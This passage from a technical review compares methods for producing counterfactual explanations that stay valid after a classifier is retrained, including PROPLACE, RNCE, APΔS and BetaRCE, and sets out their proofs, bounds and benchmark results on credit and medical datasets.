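In the two-feature example, if we ignore the region, step 1 might first return the ordinary counterfactual (0.7, 0.7). The worst model for this point has weights −1.1 and 0.9 and gives it a score of −0.14, so the algorithm adds that model to the list. The closest point that both models accept is (0.409, 0.5), at a distance of 0.291. The same model is the worst for this point too, but the score is now zero, so the algorithm stops. One extra model is enough because the same shift lowers the score most for every input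 with positive feature values. In a neural network, the worst shift depends on the counterfactual, so the list can grow longer.

The result is the closest robust counterfactual in the region if the solver solves both steps exactly. Step 1 considers only some of the models in Δ, so its answer is never further away than the closest point that satisfies all of them. If that answer satisfies all of them, it is therefore the closest point that does. As with RNCE, a solution always exists if the training data contain a Δ-robust example.

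Jiang and colleagues also prove that the algorithm stops, which is less obvious because Δ contains infinitely many models that could join the list. They introduce two small tolerances, σ > t > 0. Step 1 now requires a score of at least σ from every model on the list, and the algorithm stops once the worst score is at least σ − t. If it doesn't stop in round m, the worst model gives that round's counterfactual a score below σ − t. This model joins the list, so it must give every later counterfactual a score of at least σ, which is more than t higher.

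A network's score cannot change arbitrarily fast. If L is the most it can change per unit of distance, the counterfactual from round m must lie more than t/L from every later one. One can therefore draw a ball of diameter t/L around each counterfactual without any two balls overlapping. If the search region fits inside a ball of radius R, all the small balls fit inside one of radius R + t/(2L). Comparing volumes in d dimensions, where d is the number of features, gives a limit on the number of rounds:

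m < (2RL/t + 1)^d.

The printed proof takes L from the original network but applies it to the shifted ones. This gap is easy to close because Δ limits every weight, so some value of L is large enough for all the shifted networks. The bound shows that the algorithm finishes, but it is too large to be a useful estimate of how long that takes. With 21 features and 2RL/t equal to 10, the bound is about 7 × 10²¹ rounds.

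A more practical problem with step 2 is that the paper presents it as a MILP, but the printed constraints multiply the unknown weights by unknown node values, which makes them non-linear. The code in robustx, the group's software library, therefore turns on the solver's option for non-convex problems, which are generally harder to solve. The original MILP test avoids this multiplication, and one can work out from its solution which weights produce the lowest score.

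Weighted averages can also give yes-or-no features meaningless values. The method can accommodate categorical features, according to the 2023 paper, but robustx treats every feature as continuous, so a yes-or-no feature could come out as 0.3.

### What plausibility costs

Jiang and colleagues compared PROPLACE with six other methods on four datasets: Adult (incomes), COMPAS (reoffending), and GMC and HELOC (both on credit). They generated counterfactuals for 50 refused inputs per dataset and tested them on 20 retrained networks. Ten were trained on the original data plus an equal amount of new data, and ten on the original data with 1% left out.

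All counterfactuals from PROPLACE and MILP-R were Δ-robust and stayed valid on every retrained network, so the two methods differ only in distance and plausibility. Plausibility in this table is the raw local outlier factor. Values near 1 are best, and Jiang and colleagues treat values above 1.5 as a sign of outliers.

| Dataset | Distance, MILP-R | Distance, PROPLACE | Outlier factor, MILP-R | Outlier factor, PROPLACE |
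|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.024 | 0.046 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| COMPAS | 0.040 | 0.039 | 1.71 | 1.24 |
| GMC | 0.059 | 0.058 | 2.08 | 1.24 |
| HELOC | 0.044 | 0.057 | 2.48 | 1.04 |

PROPLACE's counterfactuals were more plausible than MILP-R's on all four datasets. The added plausibility nearly doubled the distance from the original input on Adult and increased it by 30% on HELOC, but on the other two datasets PROPLACE's counterfactuals were slightly closer. PROPLACE searches a smaller region, so it couldn't have found closer counterfactuals if MILP-R had found the closest robust ones. MILP-R evidently goes farther than necessary on real data too.

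The experiment doesn't show how much distance the guarantee itself adds, because Jiang and colleagues tuned every method for retraining validity, including the standard gradient search of Wachter and colleagues. That search had an average distance of 0.175 on the Adult dataset, far more than either robust method. Tuning also helped ROAR, which had a retraining validity of 96% to 99%, although its counterfactuals were about two to six times as far away as PROPLACE's.

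Robust Bayesian Recourse gives a better indication of how much distance the guarantee adds, because it is based on how the data are distributed and offers no proof for Δ. On Adult, its counterfactuals all stayed valid on the 20 retrained networks, though none was Δ-robust. Their average distance was 0.031, a third less than PROPLACE's, so an applicant who cared only about those 20 networks would have had to make larger changes than necessary with PROPLACE. On HELOC, however, only 80% of the method's counterfactuals stayed valid, and a bank using it has no proof beforehand that its own will.

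The group's later work moves away from such proofs. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) train a generative model that learns several typical examples of each class. They then generate a path of increasingly typical counterfactuals from the applicant to each example of the wanted class. The end points stayed valid on all 20 retrained models in each test, but the method does not certify Δ-robustness, and they leave theoretical guarantees to future work.

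## Do the guarantees hold when a model is really retrained?

A proof of Δ-robustness covers a retrained model only if no weight or bias has moved by more than δ. A bank therefore has to choose δ before it gives advice, without knowing how much retraining will change the model. If δ is too small, the proof won't cover the next model, and if it is too large, applicants have to make bigger changes than necessary or get no advice.

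### Two ways to choose δ

In their 2024 article, Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to choose δ. They split each of four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, GMC and HELOC) in half, train a network on the first half and treat the second half as data that arrive later.

The 2022 paper measures how far continued training on some of the new data moves the parameters. With 10% of the new data, the largest change to any parameter averaged between about 0.04 and 0.09, depending on the dataset. A bank that knows how fast it collects data could estimate how many weeks or months of new data would cause a change of that size.

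Measuring how far the parameters move doesn't help a bank that retrains from scratch, because the new parameters can end up arbitrarily far from the old ones. Jiang and colleagues instead choose δ by trial and error. They train several new models, start with a tiny δ and generate Δ-robust counterfactuals for a validation set. If any counterfactual fails on any of the new models, they raise δ and try again. With ten retrained networks per dataset, they stopped at a δ of 0.02 on all four datasets, which is about how far the parameters move when training continues on only 2% of the new data.

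Jiang and colleagues take the low value as confirming that the guarantee is conservative. The guarantee has to cover the worst shift in Δ. In a linear model with 21 features, each equal to 0.5, that shift moves every weight by δ in the harmful direction and lowers the score by 10.5δ. If each weight instead moves by a random amount of up to δ, the score typically changes by about 1.3δ, and the change is as likely to help the applicant as to harm them. A margin that covers the worst shift for δ = 0.02 is therefore about as large as the typical effect of random shifts of up to 0.16.

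When δ is chosen by trial and error, however, it sets the size of a safety margin, much as the threshold τ does in RobX. The proof does not cover a network that has changed by more than δ, so the evidence for full retraining is that the counterfactuals remained valid on ten networks. The group had called ROAR and RobX heuristic for relying on this kind of evidence.

The measured δ can also be too small. For a logistic regression model on COMPAS, the measured δ was 0.01, while trial and error gave 0.08. All of RNCE's counterfactuals were proven robust for a δ of 0.01, but only 86% stayed valid after retraining.

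### Certified and uncertified methods compared

The same article compares eleven methods on small networks with two hidden layers. For each dataset, Jiang and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 20 inputs, repeated this five times and tested the counterfactuals on 15 retrained networks. They trained some of these networks from scratch on all the data and some on the first half with 1% left out, and produced others by continuing training on 10% of the new data.

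The table gives the HELOC results for seven of the methods. MCE (called MILP in the 2022 paper) is the exact search for the closest counterfactual, and MCE-R adds the robustness loop. RNCE is the version without the line search.

| Method | Retraining validity | Δ-validity at δ = 0.02 | Distance | Outlier factor | Seconds for 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 22% | 0% | 0.014 | 1.40 | 1.2 |
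| Nearest neighbour | 36% | 0% | 0.053 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| Robust Bayesian Recourse | 59% | 0% | 0.038 | 1.08 | 111 |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 | 2.0 |
| ST-CE | 100% | 40% | 0.078 | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| MCE-R, small δ | 100% | 100% | 0.031 | 1.94 | 13 |
| RNCE, small δ | 100% | 100% | 0.083 | 1.04 | 33 |
| MCE-R, large δ | 100% | 100% | 0.049 | 3.04 | 19 |
| RNCE, large δ | 100% | 100% | 0.150 | 1.13 | 671 |

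The robustness loop raised MCE's retraining validity from 22% to 100%. But ST-CE, which doesn't certify robustness, also reached 100%, even though 60% of its counterfactuals fail the Δ-robustness test at 0.02. On the other three datasets, ST-CE's retraining validity was between 98.7% and 100%. Its counterfactuals also have nearly the same distance and plausibility as those from RNCE at the small δ. MCE-R has a clearer advantage over ST-CE because its counterfactuals are less than half as distant, although they resemble real data less.

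Certification also takes longer when δ is large. On networks with at most 20 nodes per hidden layer, RNCE needed 33 seconds for 20 inputs at the small δ and 671 seconds at the large one. It solves an optimisation problem for every training example it tests, and more examples fail at the large δ, so it has to test more of them. Testing all the examples in advance cut the time for about 2,000 refused inputs on HELOC from 1,052 seconds to 44.

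RNCE needs full access to the model and its training data, and the Δ-robustness test needs the model's parameters. The bank has this access, but an applicant or an outside auditor could not check a certificate without the bank's cooperation.

Researchers can run such comparisons themselves with the group's open-source library. *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) describes its nine robust methods, including several by other groups, and its tools for measuring Δ-validity and retraining validity. In the paper's example, with default settings and a δ of 0.005, RNCE found Δ-robust counterfactuals for all 102 inputs in 4 seconds. MCE-R took 138 seconds and found them for only 65% of inputs, although it had perfect Δ-validity at its target δ throughout the 2024 benchmark. MCE-R's loop evidently depends a lot on its settings.

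### Different parameters, same decisions

The main objection to Δ-robustness is that distance between parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues point out in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) that a network's parameters can change drastically while its decisions on realistic inputs hardly change.

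For example, suppose the two hidden nodes in the small network used earlier, max(0, x₀ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₀), swap places and keep their connections. The network still computes the same output for every input. But the weight from x₀ to the first hidden node changes from 1 to −1, so the distance between the two networks is 2, which is 20 times the δ of 0.1 used in that example.

A hidden layer with 20 nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and nothing makes two training runs with different random starting weights arrive at the same one. Matching up the nodes before measuring the distance would help only partly, because in a ReLU network you can multiply all the weights and the bias going into a hidden node by ten, and divide the weights coming out of it by ten, without changing any output.

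Hamman and colleagues therefore define *naturally occurring* model change by its effect on the outputs. They treat the retrained model as random and require that its average output at each input equal the old model's output. The output may vary only a little where there are data, but a lot elsewhere. They also assume a limit γ on how much any retrained model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs.

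To score a counterfactual x′, they draw k random points xᵢ around it and calculate its *stability*,

R = (1/k) Σᵢ (m(xᵢ) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖),

where m(xᵢ) is the old model's output, between 0 and 1, and ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance. They prove that the new model's output at x′ is at least R − ε with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γₘ)²σ²)),

where σ is the spread of the random points and γₘ is the old model's own limit on how fast its output changes. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the new model probably accepts the counterfactual.

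This guarantee allows for reordered nodes, but its assumptions are demanding. It assumes that the average output stays the same after retraining, which fails if loans have become riskier and the new model gives lower scores overall. The theorem also assumes that the new model's average output around the counterfactual differs from the old model's by less than ε/2, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Because γ is usually unknown, the version that Hamman and colleagues use in practice replaces the term γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ with |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)|, and the proof does not cover this replacement.

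In their tests with 50 retrained networks for each kind of change, the practical version still worked well. When networks were retrained on HELOC with new random starting weights, 39% of the closest counterfactuals stayed valid. Moving them to more stable points with the method raised this to 98%, but also increased the average distance from 0.40 to 1.02. A variant that picks real examples from the data, as ST-CE does, reached only 84%, so ST-CE's perfect score on HELOC in the Imperial benchmark may not carry over to other settings.

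### Testing random shifts

Marzari and colleagues replied in 2024 that each definition covers changes that the other does not. One of their examples is a network with a single parameter θ that outputs 0.5 for every input up to θ. If θ already equals the largest input in the data, raising it changes no output on the data. Any such increase is naturally occurring, however large, but no fixed δ covers them all.

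For the other direction, they take a network that outputs 0.52 and randomly shift its weights by up to 0.3. The average output is then no longer exactly 0.52, so these shifts don't count as naturally occurring. The difference in this example is only about 0.0001, but in experiments on three datasets they detected a difference for at least half of the counterfactuals in every setting.

So neither Δ-robustness nor a guarantee for naturally occurring change implies the other. This does not answer the objection, though, because a bank needs to know which definition better describes retraining. The example with θ supports Hamman and colleagues' point that parameters can move far without changing any decisions.

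Marzari and colleagues keep the limit on parameter changes but give up the worst-case proof, because the exact problem is NP-complete. Their method, APΔS, draws n random shifts from Δ and checks whether the counterfactual is valid under all of them. If it were valid for less than a share R of the shifts, it would pass all n tests with probability below Rⁿ. A counterfactual that passes them all is therefore valid for at least a share R of the shifts, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and 99.9% confidence, this takes about 1,380 samples, whatever the size of the network.

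The test is much weaker than a proof, because up to 0.5% of the shifts may still invalidate the counterfactual and random sampling is unlikely to find the most harmful ones. In the linear example with 21 features, the chance that a random shift moves every weight in the harmful direction is about one in two million. Retraining also doesn't change the weights at random, so if the new data contain many defaults by people with the applicant's improved profile, it will push many weights in the harmful direction together.

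The confidence level also applies to a single test, but the method tests one candidate after another until one passes. The more candidates it tests, the more likely a fragile counterfactual is to pass by chance. A bank that wants to rely on the 99.9% should test the final counterfactual again with fresh samples.

In exchange, APΔS recommends smaller changes. On the diabetes data from the 2022 paper, the average distance between an input and its counterfactual fell from 0.212 with MILP-R to 0.077 with APΔS, and all the counterfactuals from both methods stayed valid after retraining. On the credit data, the distance fell only from 0.031 to 0.028, and the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid after retraining fell from 100% to 94%.

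Marzari and colleagues also measured how far retraining moved the parameters in these experiments. The largest change was 0.27 on the diabetes data, where δ was 0.11, and 1.28 on the credit data, where δ was 0.05. Every MILP-R counterfactual remained valid even though these changes exceeded δ. Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case guarantees may be too strict in practice, but the result fits Hamman and colleagues' explanation equally well.

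### Guarantees based on retrained models

A bank can also sample the models that retraining might produce, instead of relying on parameter distance. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduces a method for this called BetaRCE. The user specifies what may change, such as the training data, the random starting weights or the architecture. BetaRCE then trains a sample of such models and moves a counterfactual until enough of them give it the desired outcome.

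The guarantee is a lower bound on the share of all such models that would accept the counterfactual. With 32 sampled models and 95% confidence, the bound is about 94% if all of them accept it. If one rejects it, the bound falls to about 88%, so a bank that requires 90% needs all 32 to accept. The method works for any type of model, and the same 32 models can be used for every applicant. But the guarantee holds only if the bank correctly describes how it will retrain its model.

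*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of fixed values. Its method, PSCE, looks for counterfactuals that the network gives a high and stable probability of being in the wanted class. If this probability is at least p before an update, it is at least p − 2√(D/2) afterwards, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution over the parameters has changed.

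As with δ, nobody knows D before the update. With p at 95%, the bound drops below 50% once D exceeds about 0.1. In Duell and Fan's worked example, each update added 1% of the data at a very low learning rate, and D stayed below 0.0005.

### An independent test

Most of these methods were evaluated by their own developers, who also chose which model changes to test. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, September 2026) is a comparison that tests every method against the same changed models. Kostrzewa and Zięba are not entirely neutral, since they had proposed a rival method with one of BetaRCE's developers in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026), but they left that method out of the comparison.

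They used four datasets and trained five base networks for each, with two hidden layers of 32 nodes. For every base network, they made 25 variants of each of eight kinds of change, or 4,000 changed models in total, and used none of them to generate counterfactuals or tune methods. The kinds of change differ in how many of the base network's decisions on the test data they reverse:

| Kind of change | Decisions reversed |
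|---|---|
| Training on a random resample of the data (bootstrap) | 4.9% |
| Different architecture | 4.7% |
| New random starting weights | 4.6% |
| Some training labels flipped | 3.7% |
| Different training settings | 3.1% |
| Data added | 2.2% |
| Data removed | 1.9% |
| Random parameter shifts of up to 0.05 | 0.95% |

Parameter shifts, the only kind of change Δ is designed to describe, change the fewest decisions. The next table gives the average validity over all eight kinds of change, and the average distance. The distances can't be compared with those in the Imperial papers, because Kostrzewa and Zięba scale the features differently. They ran RobX with two thresholds, and the table shows the results for the lower one.

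| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8%, 1.16 | 58.6%, 0.45 | 60.2%, 0.31 | 52.1%, 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.69 | 83.5%, 0.28 | 95.7%, 0.24 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8%, 1.55 | 85.9%, 1.20 | 82.0%, 0.72 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.86 | 99.3%, 1.13 | 97.1%, 0.53 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.57 | 97.9%, 1.34 | 98.9%, 0.86 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
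| RobX | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100.0%, 1.36 | 99.9%, 0.80 | 100.0%, 0.96 |

RobX, which has no worst-case certificate, had the highest validity on every dataset. Its counterfactuals were 22% further away than RNCE's on Breast Cancer, but the distances were about equal on Diabetes and HELOC, and RobX's were slightly shorter on Wine Quality. The higher threshold increased RobX's distances by 36% to 71% but hardly improved its validity, which was already almost perfect.

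APΔS's counterfactuals had the shortest distances but were the least reliable. On Breast Cancer, 94% stayed valid after random parameter shifts, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights. The choice of δ probably explains much of this. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured δ from short updates on a small pool of new data, and got less than 0.008 on Breast Cancer but almost 0.05 on HELOC, where APΔS did much better.

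A larger δ is not a general solution. When the researchers measured δ between independently trained networks, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.96, and at these values APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the 30 requests they tried. They also retested the final APΔS counterfactuals with fresh samples. On Wine Quality, only 78% of requests ended with a counterfactual that passed the retest.

RNCE did well with a δ of only 0.005, far too small to cover retraining from scratch. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute its high validity to "a property of our retraining procedures, not of the certificate". They are right that the proof doesn't cover these models, and that other ways of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. But the Δ-robustness test seems useful as a filter. Without it, RNCE is essentially the nearest-neighbour method, which had a validity of 82% to 95%. Adding the test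 raised validity by 4 to 17 percentage points and increased the distance by 1% to 19%.

### What a certificate still offers

A certificate, unlike a high benchmark score, has a condition that the bank can check. After an update, the bank can subtract the old parameters from the new ones and find the largest difference. If that is no more than δ, every certified counterfactual is still valid. The bank could also enforce this limit during training, though this might make the model less accurate.

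An even simpler check would be to run all outstanding counterfactuals through the new model, which would also work after retraining from scratch. But this check can only reveal failures once applicants have acted on the advice. With a certificate, the bank knows in advance which updates are safe, so it can promise to honour its advice for a set period and limit its updates accordingly.

Keeping the promise would restrict the bank considerably. The limit applies to the total change since the bank gave the advice, so a series of small updates can exceed it. An applicant may need months to raise their income, and the bank would have to stay within the limit for all of that time. In the 2024 experiments, a δ of 0.02 allowed continued training on only about 2% of the new data.
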